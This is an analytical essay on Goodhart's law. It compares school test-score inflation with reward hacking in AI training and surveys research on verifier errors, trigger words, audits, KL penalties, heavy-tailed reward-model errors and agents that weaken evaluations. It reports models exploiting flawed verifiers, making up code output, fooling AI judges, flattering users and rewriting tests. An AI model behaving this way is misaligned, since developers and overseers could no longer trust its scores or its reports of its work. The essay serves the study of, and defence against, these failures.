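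The state can solve this problem with an audit test, a second test that schools haven't coached for. In this example, real quality is the only thing that affects both scores, so their covariance equals the variance of real quality. From this, the state can calculate that it should keep one-third of a single year's score. It should therefore run the audit test before it sets the shrinkage.

The audit results also need shrinkage. If each test has a standard error of 0.20 for a grade of 25 pupils and the errors are independent, the difference between the two has a standard error of 0.28. The gap between KIRIS and NAEP in fourth-grade mathematics was 0.44, only about one and a half times that. A state that punished individual small schools for such gaps would often be punishing them for chance variation.

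### Random errors and errors a model can learn

AI training has a similar mixture of problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic verifier checks a language model's answers, for example by comparing them with an answer key or running code against tests. The model writes several answers to each question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

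*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random verifier errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, right answers earn a reward 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. The gap between them is 0.6 instead of 1, so the model learns in the right direction, but more slowly. If both error rates are 50%, the gap is zero and the model can't learn from the reward.

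*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% without flips. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, so tolerance to noise also depends on the model.

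A systematic error depends on something in the answer, such as its format or a particular word, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a verifier for sums with decimals. With a correct verifier, their models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. When the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy settled at 64.3%. When the word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%.

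The trigger word also affected the rest of the answer. With "Certainly", a model opened politely and then did the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that two figures largely explain what happens: how often the trigger appears before training, and how answers containing it compare with the average. Training collapses if a frequent trigger goes with worse answers, and stalls at a middling level if it goes with better ones. A rare trigger that goes with worse answers tends to disappear. To calculate these figures, though, a designer needs to know the trigger and be able to check which answers are right.

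The verifier's initial error rate is much less informative. One version accepted answers close to the right number, on either side. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept only the overestimates or only the underestimates in this range, it made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse. The models probably learned to aim too high or too low.

A remedy can also stop being appropriate during training. In the two-sided version, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500. A designer who had measured its errors before training could reasonably have treated them as noise. One standard correction for noise divides by the gap between the rates at which the verifier accepts right and wrong answers. This multiplies the signal by 1.7 if the gap is 0.6 and by 10 if it is 0.1. Once the verifier accepts everything, the gap is zero and no correction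 can recover the signal.

Models don't find every flaw in a reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies errors in a real set of tests and locates them for each task before training. Gupta and Joshi report that training on one leaky set of coding tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new tests by only 0.20. The share of reward that went to wrong code didn't grow over 800 steps.

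### What each control left behind

Several teams have tried remedies for these errors, but Gupta and Joshi found that most tested against only one type. No remedy has been shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

| Remedy | What it fixed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting rewards for a known error rate | Much of the loss from rejecting right answers in unusual formats | Wrong answer keys that repeat the model's own mistakes |
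| Retraining an AI judge on known triggers | All eight collapses in the tests | New triggers, which fooled the judge 8.75% to 31% of the time |
| Using a true verifier every tenth step | Training that had stalled | Collapse, and the triggers themselves |

The first remedy is the closest to shrinkage, because it adjusts a score for a known amount of error. It failed on the wrong answer keys even when the researchers gave it the true error rate. Retraining the judge is security engineering, and as a security engineer would expect, the developers then had to search for the next weakness.

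The true verifier checks the goal, but Egashira and colleagues used it only as an occasional source of reward. Using it every tenth step was enough for the versions that had stalled, while preventing collapse took every second step. In most cases, the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers.

Some remedies for one type of error make another type more likely. Gupta and Joshi describe a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers on a mathematics test but accepted no wrong ones. An AI judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers. To recover right answers, some developers send only the rejected answers to an AI judge. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points in one study, but the researchers didn't report how often their judge accepted wrong answers. If a wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing each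 of two independent checks, it has a 19% chance of passing at least one. Re-marking only the Regents papers that had narrowly failed carried the same risk. It could save pupils from an unlucky mark, but it also gave teachers an opportunity to inflate marks.

### What the verifier can't reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) explains why a developer can't solve this problem using only the verifier's feedback. It divides answers into right answers, hacks (wrong answers that the verifier accepts) and rejected answers. The model earns the same reward for a hack as for a right answer, so a developer can't tell from a rising reward which of the two is becoming more common.

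In their simplest example, the model can give only one answer of each type. Let p be the total probability of the two accepted answers. During training, the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to right answers changes at this rate:

(1 − p) × (probability of the hack − probability of the right answer)

Whichever answer starts out more common extends its lead, so a hack that starts at 30% pulls further ahead of a right answer that starts at 20%. This rule is exact only in the example, because in a real model a change to one answer also affects similar answers. In a slightly larger simulation in which hacks started as 30% of the accepted answers, right answers became more common at first and then less common. The reward kept rising throughout, so a team that checked only the early stages would have missed the decline.

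Moya and colleagues then prove that no method that relies only on verifier feedback can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing right answers. Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B. In one world A is right and B is a hack, and in the other it is the reverse. However much feedback the verifier gives, it is identical in both worlds, so any method that relies only on it changes the model in the same way in both. If the method makes B less common, it reduces hacks in the first world and right answers in the second.

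This applies to conservatism too. In an idealised setting, a KL penalty limits how far the model moves. Suppose the verifier accepts 70% of the original model's answers and the penalty has a weight of 10. The KL divergence then can't exceed 0.3/10 = 0.03, and the share of any group of answers can't change by more than about 12 percentage points. If 5% of the original answers were hacks, at most about 17% will be after training. This limits the damage, but it also prevents the share of right answers from rising by more than about 12 points.

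They also examined a penalty, inspired by tie training, that discourages changes in the relative probability of two accepted answers. The designer may know only that the verifier accepted both answers, not that they are equally good. In that case one may be a hack, and the penalty can undo the model's progress towards the right one.

The proof shows that no such method is guaranteed to work on every possible task, but these methods may still work on particular tasks. The proof also doesn't apply if the designer knows something about right answers that the verifier doesn't check.

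### Auditing a sample of answers

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers, which means checking whether they are actually correct. They tested this on a small Qwen model that had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with a correct last pair and wrong earlier digits, so the model could pass by copying the hint. They trained the model for 20 rounds, with 320 answers in total.

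Their basic method pushes the model away from the hacks that the audits find. If they audit a quarter of the accepted answers, they weight each hack they find four times as heavily to account for those they missed. A refined version removes the part of this push that would make the verifier accept fewer answers. The table gives results on new questions, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Right answers | Hacks |
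|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier reward only | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Refined method, all accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Refined method, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Basic method, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing mattered far more than refining the method. The refined method learned faster, reaching 85.0% right answers after five rounds compared with 65.6% for the basic method, but it had no advantage by the end. With the refined method, auditing a quarter of the answers took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing them all.

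These results are impressive for so few audits, but the task was easy to audit. The experimenters had planted one obvious hack, and the audits were never wrong. Moya and colleagues also assumed that the verifier never rejects a right answer. If it does, audits of accepted answers won't find the mistake, so a developer would need to audit some rejected answers too.

An audit can also become out of date. Moya and colleagues warn that a correction that works against hacks at one stage may weaken or reverse as the model changes. If the designer keeps using the same audited answers, the model may move to hacks outside that set. Auditing a new random sample in each round avoids this in principle, as long as every accepted answer has some chance of being audited.

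### When the matched remedies disagree

So far, the remedies have mostly left each other's problems unsolved, but they can also conflict. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing the option with the highest score for noise, a less extreme option for extremal failure, and the option with the highest score on a very simple proxy for adversaries.

Suppose the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8 among genuine options, but one option in a thousand is a fake. Every fake scores higher than any genuine option and has a true value of 0, which is the average. The table shows the average true value of the options chosen by two decision-makers. One takes the option with the top score, and the other checks options from the top score down and takes the first genuine one.

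| Options searched | Takes the top score | Checks first | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.82 | 2.01 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 2.59 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 3.08 | 11 |

Without the check, a longer search eventually hurts, because the decision-maker will almost certainly find a fake. Garrabrant's advice on noise is therefore worthless with 10,000 options. If she follows his advice on extremes and picks at random from the top 1%, she gets 1.94 on average. If she instead follows his advice on adversaries and uses a cruder proxy that nobody can fake, with a correlation of 0.5, the top option is worth 1.93, unless that proxy also breaks down at extreme scores.

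The check is better than either, at 3.08, and it takes about eleven inspections out of 10,000 options. It also resolves the conflict between the remedies, because taking the top score is right again once the fakes are gone. The decision-maker doesn't need to know whether a fake is a lie, an accident or a freak case, but she does need a check that recognises fakes, and that check can fail too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which training against AI judges that reason before answering produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used as the true standard.

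### Which remedy to apply first

None of these studies varied the order of the remedies, but the way they work suggests an order. It makes sense to close known loopholes first, as New York did when it changed who marks the exams. Otherwise a team spends its audits rediscovering a problem it could have removed. Next comes checking a random sample of current results against the goal, because this can reveal problems nobody has thought of.

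Shrinkage should come after both, because the right amount depends on the errors that remain. In the coached schools example, the state should keep one-third of each score while the inflation lasts and one-half after it ends. If it kept using one-third after that, it would underrate its best schools. Similarly, a developer should correct a verifier's rewards for noise after any retraining, because retraining changes the verifier's error rates.

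Conservatism is useful throughout because it limits how far a model can move between audits. This may matter more than its role as a remedy for extreme scores. Moya and colleagues didn't use a KL penalty in their language-model experiment, so they didn't test conservatism combined with audits. A very strong penalty would have prevented their model from learning the task.

### What the labels contributed

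The school case is a good defence of the categories. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that defining the kinds separately is useful even though they often occur together, and the three school problems did need different solutions. Shrinkage can't restore an altered mark, new marking rules can't make a small school's average less noisy, and neither can show that pupils have learned only how to pass one test.

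Each problem also left a different sign in the data, and a state that knew about all three would have had reason to look for these signs before choosing a remedy. Luck causes larger swings in small schools, and these tend to reverse the next year. Coaching produces gains that don't appear on another test. Altered marks leave a gap just below the pass mark.

However, the labels were less useful for choosing the details of a remedy. One could call the coaching in Kentucky causal, because it raised scores more than it raised learning, or adversarial, because schools wanted the rewards. A second test was a good idea either way. A state that called the altered marks adversarial might have tried to end the rewards for schools, but the rewards don't seem to have caused the alterations.

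The labels are even harder to use in AI training, because a flaw that behaves like noise at first can become one the model exploits fifty steps later. Moya and colleagues reduced hacks without deciding which kind of failure they had, but they had a perfect check for every answer they audited. Kentucky's second test showed only that the state's gains were inflated, so the state still had to find out how its schools had produced them.

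## Do other descriptions of a failure predict the remedy better?

The four Goodhart kinds are one way to describe how a measure went wrong. Statisticians look at how an error is distributed, and economists ask whether the person or AI system being judged can weaken the evaluation. Machine learning researchers often look for the part of the training process that caused the failure. The tests used for the four kinds also apply to these descriptions. Each should point to a remedy that works better for that failure than for others, and a team should be able to apply the description before trying the remedy.

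### The tail of the error

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as t grows. If that chance is 1/t³, for example, errors above 20 are 8 times rarer than errors above 10. If it is e⁻ᵗ, they are about 22,000 times rarer.

This matters even in the simplest regressional case, where the proxy is the goal plus an independent error. Suppose the goal is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error has variance 3. The table shows the average true value of the options with each score, for a normal error and for a heavy-tailed error of the same variance (Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom).

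| Score | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

If the error is normally distributed, the option with the highest score is the best choice. But with a heavy-tailed error, an option that scores 3 is better on average than one that scores 20, because a score of 20 almost always comes from an extreme error. The highest-scoring of 10,000 options has an average true value of about 1.9 in the normal case and less than 0.2 in the heavy-tailed case.

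Both columns describe regressional failure, since the error is independent of the goal and nobody intervenes or cheats. Yet Garrabrant's advice to take the top score is right for one column and nearly worthless for the other. The normal model's shrinkage formula, which here divides every score by 4, also forecasts 5 for an option worth 0.2. A Bayes estimate with the right error distribution would reproduce the last column and choose a score near 3, but the label "regressional" does not specify that distribution.

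In the heavy-tailed case, the error follows the same distribution for every option, so optimisation has not reached a range where the relation between score and goal changes. The case could still be called extremal, because the average goal rises and then falls as the score increases. The two labels describe the same data but lead to different remedies.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several such cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). They select the top fraction of options by proxy score and check whether the proxy and the goal still correlate within that group. They call the effect weak if further optimisation becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful.

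Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1, the error follows a power law with density proportional to x^−3.5, and the decision-maker keeps only options whose score (goal plus error) is above 2. An option worth 0 needs an error above 2 to pass, so the scores of such options that pass average 3.33. An option worth 1 needs an error above 1, and those errors average 1.67, so its score averages 2.67. Among the options that pass, those worth less therefore score higher on average, and the correlation between proxy and goal is negative. As the cut-off rises further, the average goal falls back to what a random choice would give.

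If the proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for power-law errors is to select at least the top 14% of options. For normal errors, their formula implies that the correlation among the selected options remains substantial until selection is stricter than about the top one in 50 billion. A team that knew only the correlation could not tell which limit applied.

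A heavy tail in the goal has the opposite effect when it is thicker than the error's tail. If both follow power laws, the highest scores then come mostly from excellent options, and the correlation rises towards 1 as selection gets stricter.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

Chatbot developers rely on the KL penalty to keep a model close to the outputs for which its reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this protection can fail completely if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed.

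Suppose a developer trains a model to maximise the proxy minus a penalty for KL divergence. The model leaves nearly all its behaviour unchanged, but gives answers whose error exceeds some large threshold t with a total probability of 5/t. Since each of these errors is larger than t, the average error rises by at least about 5.

The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare these answers used to be. If the original model gave them with probability q, the cost is approximately:

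(5/t) × log(5/(t × q))

The first factor shrinks as the threshold rises, because the model needs fewer of the more extreme answers. The logarithm grows, because those answers were originally rarer. If q is 1/t³, the logarithm grows very slowly and the cost falls towards zero. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and cancels the decrease in the first factor. The table gives the cost for three error distributions.

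| Threshold t | Power law (1/t³) | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 4.8 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 0.072 | 5.0 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.0095 | 5.0 | 25,000 |

Other methods can raise a light-tailed error with less KL divergence. But if the error is normal with variance 1, the smallest KL divergence that raises its average by 5 is 12.5. With the power law there is no lower limit. A model could raise its average error by 5, or even 500, with an arbitrarily small KL divergence by using a high enough threshold.

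A light-tailed goal can't rise in the same way. For a goal that is normally distributed with variance 1, a KL divergence of 0.0095 allows an increase of at most 0.14. So in the last row, the proxy has gained at least 5 points while the goal has gained almost nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They show that the argument also applies to language models, because adding a given word to a text always produces the same new text, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

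They also checked that the problem is not specific to KL divergence. Suppose a decision-maker picks at random among the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal returns to its starting value. If the error's tail is light enough, and the goal is independent of it and has no upper limit, the average goal grows without limit. As in the earlier table, this is because when a sum is huge and one part of it is heavy-tailed, that part usually makes up nearly all of the sum.

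The proof shows that some catastrophic policies have a very high proxy reward and a tiny KL divergence, but not that training leads to them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, which may still allow the goal to rise. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a fixed value. A model trained this way can raise its reward by making its hacks more extreme, and keep the divergence fixed by hacking less often or giving worse answers the rest of the time. Once the reward from the hacks is large, worse answers reduce its total reward very little.

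For heavy-tailed errors, the better remedy is to limit the reward itself, either by capping it or by transforming it so that extreme values count for less. Researchers who train systems on Atari games, for example, clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. The chi-squared limit of Laidlaw and colleagues would also prevent the trick in the power-law example, where χ² is about 25t, which grows with the threshold.

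But capping is a bad remedy if the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If the developer clips its reward, the system is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. The shape of the error does predict the remedy here, as long as the developer knows whether the heavy tail is in the error or the goal.

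### What the reward models looked like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but the chatbot's texts are more like the answers a developer would train on.

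Random samples rarely contain the extreme cases that matter, so the researchers also ran an automatic search for token sequences that score very highly on Starling. The best one it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35. That is a very small gain for so much divergence, so the search found no sign of the catastrophic case.

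This is moderate evidence that these two reward models have light-tailed errors. The researchers measured the scores, not the errors, though they argue that it would be unusual for a heavy-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error to add up to a light-tailed score. Their search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and both reward models are small by today's standards.

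The measurement is hard to reconcile with Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that the gold reward rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, loosening the KL penalty should make the goal rise without limit. They think the errors are most likely not independent of the goal, so that the answers with the most inflated scores also tend to be bad ones. They also mention that a stronger search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's own reward models might have had them.

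### Errors that depend on the goal

A team that has measured the tail also needs to know whether the error depends on an option's true value, which is harder to find out. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the proxy is right on average at every true value and every error is light-tailed. True values are normally distributed with variance 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with variance 4, and the others have no error. Nearly all the options with extreme scores then come from the middle group, whose true values are at most 1, so searching harder eventually stops helping.

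El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is worst. As selection gets stricter, the highest scores go to worse and worse options, and the average value of the goal among those selected falls without limit. An analyst who checked only the average and variance of the error would miss the problem.

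*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and defines four outcomes. With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options falls to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stops short of its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

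When the goal and the error are both normal and the goal has the larger variance, the outcome is benign whether or not they are correlated. Let a and b be the variances of the goal and the error, and c their covariance. The average goal among options that score above a high threshold m is then roughly:

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If a is 1 and b is 0.5, a threshold of 6 gives an average goal of about 4 with no covariance, 3.75 with a covariance of 0.25, and 4.5 with a covariance of −0.25. In all three cases, a team can keep optimising and only needs to adjust its forecast.

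Majka and El-Mhamdi study heavy-tailed errors that tend to be larger when the goal is smaller. The goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. As the threshold m rises, the average goal falls towards 0 roughly in proportion to (1/m)^(b − 1), where b now measures how quickly the error's tail thins out. Raising the threshold tenfold reduces the average goal by a factor of about 100 if b is 3, and about 10,000 if b is 5. So the error with the lighter tail does more harm, the reverse of what happens when the error is independent of the goal.

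The tail is therefore a poor guide on its own, but it does better than the label "regressional" on one of the tests, because a team can examine the tail of its proxy scores before choosing a remedy, without observing the goal. If the scores look normally distributed far into the tail, the team can worry less about rare, very large errors. If they are heavy-tailed, it should check the goal for a few of the highest scorers before deciding whether to cap the scores or trust them.

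| Error | What harder optimisation does to the goal | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and light-tailed | Raises it or leaves it level | Keep optimising and shrink the forecast |
| Independent, with a thicker tail than the goal | Returns it to the average | Cap the score or avoid the extremes |
| Independent, with a thinner tail than a heavy-tailed goal | Raises it, with an ever better proxy | Trust the top scores and do not cap |
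| Related to the goal | Anything from a steady rise to unlimited harm | Check the goal at high scores |

Researchers use the terms for outcomes no more consistently than the four Goodhart categories. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect strong when the error follows a power law and the goal lies between 0 and 1, because the goal falls back from its peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the same combination weak, because the goal ends at its average rather than its minimum. The tail of the error distribution is more useful than the outcome because a team can examine it before optimising.

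### Agents that weaken the evaluation

Economists have long known that workers neglect the parts of a job that their employer does not measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. An agent has limited effort to divide among the many qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them.

Suppose an assistant's accuracy, friendliness and honesty about uncertainty matter equally, with a weight of 1 each. The evaluation gives accuracy a weight of 1.2, friendliness 5 and honesty 0. If the evaluation and the true goal influence the agent equally, its weights are the averages of the two: 1.1 for accuracy, 3 for friendliness and 0.5 for honesty. If each quality improves with the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights. It spends 86% on friendliness, 12%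 on accuracy and 2% on honesty. The designer would want a third on each.

Wang and Huang prove that an agent described by this model always spends too little effort on the qualities that the evaluation leaves out. They also prove that the evaluation covers a shrinking share of the qualities as an agent gains tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. The second proof assumes that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Suppose half of all pairs interact and the developer can run two checks per tool. With 10 tools, there are at least 32 qualities and 20 checks, so coverage is about 60%. With 100 tools, there are at least 2,575 qualities and 200 checks, so coverage falls to about 8%.

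They therefore recommend that the developer divide the agent's weight on each quality by the true weight, and add monitoring where the ratio is far from 1. The developer can estimate the reward model's weights before deployment by calculating how its score responds to small changes in each quality. This method predicts more specifically than any Goodhart category, since it identifies the qualities that an agent will neglect. But the developer still has to think of a quality, such as honesty, before she can notice that the evaluation ignores it.

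The index is also less reliable than the paper claims. The paper states that an agent spends too much effort on any measured quality with an index above 1. In the example above, accuracy has an index of 1.1 but gets only 12% of the effort, because friendliness has an index of 3 and gets most of it. A developer should compare the indices with each other, not with 1.

So far the agent has taken the evaluation as it is, which Wang and Huang call the Goodhart regime. In this regime, measuring more can help. In what they call the Campbell regime, the agent also spends effort on making the evaluation less accurate, for instance by writing answers that are hard to check. Measuring more may then be self-defeating, because a capable agent can weaken the evaluation faster than the designer can extend it, so the designer should first make the evaluation harder to weaken.

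The distinction would be valuable if it held up, but it rests on the part of the paper that is still conjecture.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Agents neglect qualities that the evaluation omits | Proved within the model |
| Coverage shrinks towards zero as tools are added | Proved if evaluation spending grows slowly enough |
| An index above 1 means too much effort | Presented as proved, but the example above contradicts it |
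| Above some level of capability, agents begin to weaken the evaluation | Conjecture |
| Just above that level, a more capable agent can leave the designer worse off | Conjecture |

The conjectures also depend on the assumption that evaluations cover less as agents become more capable. Wang and Huang find this plausible because capable agents produce longer and more intricate work. They argue that a threshold exists because extra effort on the work itself brings diminishing gains, so at some point a capable agent gains more by weakening the evaluation. They have not shown in general that an agent crosses this threshold only once.

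A developer could look for the Campbell regime without knowing what an agent wants, which is an advantage over the adversarial category. She could have weaker and stronger models do the same tasks, carefully check a sample of the results, and see whether the evaluator makes more mistakes on the stronger models' work. Wang and Huang did not run such a test. A higher error rate on their work would be ambiguous, because the conjectures rest on the assumption that complicated work is harder to judge even if nobody is trying to mislead.

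Their definition also has a gap. It covers agents that produce work the evaluator cannot judge, but explicitly excludes agents that modify the evaluator's code. A coding agent that rewrites the tests, one of the most familiar hacks, therefore belongs to neither regime. The remedy is clear without a label, since the developer can deny the agent access to the tests.

### Where the fault arises in training

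Developers may find it more natural to ask which part of their system went wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the 2026 survey, traces reward hacking to three forces. A reward compresses many human aims into one score. Training then amplifies small faults in that score. The model and its evaluator also adapt to each other and can end up sharing blind spots. The survey groups remedies by the force they act on.

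| Force | Remedies in the group |
|---|---|
| Compression of the goal | Separate scores for separate qualities; rewards for each step of the work; written criteria; removal of misleading features |
| Amplification by training | Limits on how far the model moves; bounded rewards; early stopping; weaker search when choosing among answers |
| Mutual adaptation | Updating the evaluator on the model's new answers; training the evaluator against the model's exploits |

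Describing a failure by its training setup is practical because the developer knows that setup. She knows whether her evaluator is fixed, how strongly she is training and whether the reward is a single number, so she can see which remedies are open to her. If the evaluator has not changed since training began, for example, she can at least try updating it. If she only labels the failure "causal", she still has to find the part of her system that she could change.

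But the groups classify remedies better than they classify failures. When a chatbot pads its answers, the reward does not distinguish thorough answers from long ones, and training has amplified that flaw. A developer could reasonably start by fixing either the reward or the training. The survey warns against relying on mutual adaptation alone, because a model that supplies its own rewards can settle on shared shortcuts unless people keep contributing fresh judgements. One method, which filters irrelevant information out of a reward model, appears in two groups because it reduces compression and its filtered representation can be used to detect early that training has gone too far.

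The survey also sorts hacks into four levels by what the model exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts that imitate real reasoning, weaknesses in the judge, or the files and tools around the test. Some of these levels suggest a remedy. For sycophancy, the survey says that simple penalties can deal with phrases such as "I agree with your perspective", while a model that leaves out counterevidence needs a more complex remedy. This seems right, because a penalty on a phrase cannot affect an argument that never uses it. However, the survey reports no experiment that tried both remedies on both forms of sycophancy.

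Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, divides AI systems that carry out research into parts, such as the agents, the tools each may use, the memory they share, the way a run starts and the evaluator that scores the result, so that a fault can be traced to one of them. He then separates the common complaint that these systems lack taste into two failures with different fixes. A system may propose too few new ideas, or its evaluator may score the wrong ones too highly.

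A lack of varied ideas and a poor evaluator are easy to tell apart in principle. A researcher can count how many new approaches a system proposes before any are scored, and can compare the evaluator's scores with expert judgement on a sample of results. A better evaluator won't help if the ideas are all alike, because there is nothing good to choose from. If the ideas are varied but the evaluator ranks the weak ones highest, adding variety only gives it more weak ideas to pick. So this description lets a researcher diagnose the failure before trying a remedy, at least in systems simple enough to separate into parts.

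For the other parts, Akhbari recommends changing one at a time and seeing whether the results improve. That is a sound way to learn which part matters, but it identifies the fault by trying remedies, so it can't predict which one will work.

### A list of remedies

David Manheim, who defined the four kinds with Garrabrant, also wrote *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), a practical guide to designing measures for schools, companies and governments. He cites the four kinds and says they simplify into a few cases. Most of the guide is a list of things a designer can try.

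Some of the suggestions concern how to plan a measure. The designer can agree on the goal first, think through what causes it, imagine how people would game the measure and set dates for reviewing it. Others change the measure itself:

- using several measures, or combining them into one
- keeping the measure secret, or choosing part of it after people have acted
- drawing the weights at random
- asking for human judgement
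- rewarding people for reaching a standard, without rewarding anything beyond it
- giving up on measurement

Manheim compares these options by their side effects, such as cost, delay, complexity and unfairness. A secret measure can undermine trust, and it works best when the designer uses it only once, before people figure it out. Choosing the weights afterwards discourages gaming but delays feedback. Colleagues' ratings can capture what a count of lines of code misses, but they encourage people to flatter each other.

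Such considerations often determine which remedy is chosen, and the four Goodhart categories leave them out. A public authority has to treat people fairly and openly, so it may have to reject secrecy even if it has correctly identified an adversary. A private company may care more about giving quick feedback. Two organisations with the same kind of failure can therefore have good reasons to choose different remedies.

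Using the guide still requires some diagnosis, though. If a school is judged only on reading and arithmetic, adding even a rough measure of art and science reduces the pressure to drop them. But Manheim adds that testing more subjects does nothing to stop pupils cheating, and takes up more class time. Anyone choosing from the list therefore has to know whether the problem is neglect or cheating. Early in the guide, he also matches problems with solutions himself, suggesting a more closely related measure where a correlation collapses under selection, and a causal model together with protection against manipulation where an incentive changes people's behaviour.

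One problem Manheim describes fits none of the four kinds. Sometimes the people who choose a measure want incompatible things, or don't know what they want. A committee might want a school to produce contented adults, skilled workers and informed citizens without deciding what to do when these aims conflict. The four kinds all compare a proxy with a goal, so they don't apply when there is no agreed goal. Manheim recommends structured discussion and compromise, and points out that a measure of incompatible goals is often worse than no measure.

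Even a simple item on the list can backfire, such as rewarding people only up to a standard, which should reduce the pressure to go to extremes. In Manheim's airline example, regulators limited the hours that crews could work, and airlines then scheduled crews as close to the limit as possible. Crews may now be more overworked than before anyone measured their hours. A list gives a designer more options than the four matched remedies do, but she still has to watch what happens after choosing one.

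### How recent papers use the four kinds

If researchers found that the Goodhart categories predicted remedies, they would probably use them that way. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 on Goodhart's law and reward hacking illustrate what researchers do instead. The papers are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each use is among all the papers that cite the taxonomy.

| Paper | What it does with the four kinds | Chooses and tests a remedy by kind? |
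|---|---|---|
| Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) | Cites them as earlier work | No |
| *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) | Labels hacks by kind and says that each kind implies a different mitigation | No |
| *The Compliance Gap* (2026) | Names one failure as regressional | No |

Majka and El-Mhamdi say that the taxonomy separates useful cases but does not fully formalise the problem. They suggest combining several proxies, and their reason is statistical rather than based on a kind of failure: the errors of different proxies partly cancel. A year earlier, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had likewise treated the taxonomy as an attempt to distinguish root causes, then built their own analysis on the tail of the error distribution.

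*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* comes closest to the strong form of the claim, but neither it nor *The Compliance Gap* compares repairs across kinds.

Other recent authors who want to predict a remedy have drawn their own distinctions. Wang and Huang separate agents that work within an evaluation from agents that weaken it, and do not cite the four Goodhart categories. Akhbari separates a shortage of ideas from a bad judge. A developer could in principle check these distinctions by measuring how often the evaluator is wrong about stronger models, or how many new ideas a system proposes before anyone scores them.
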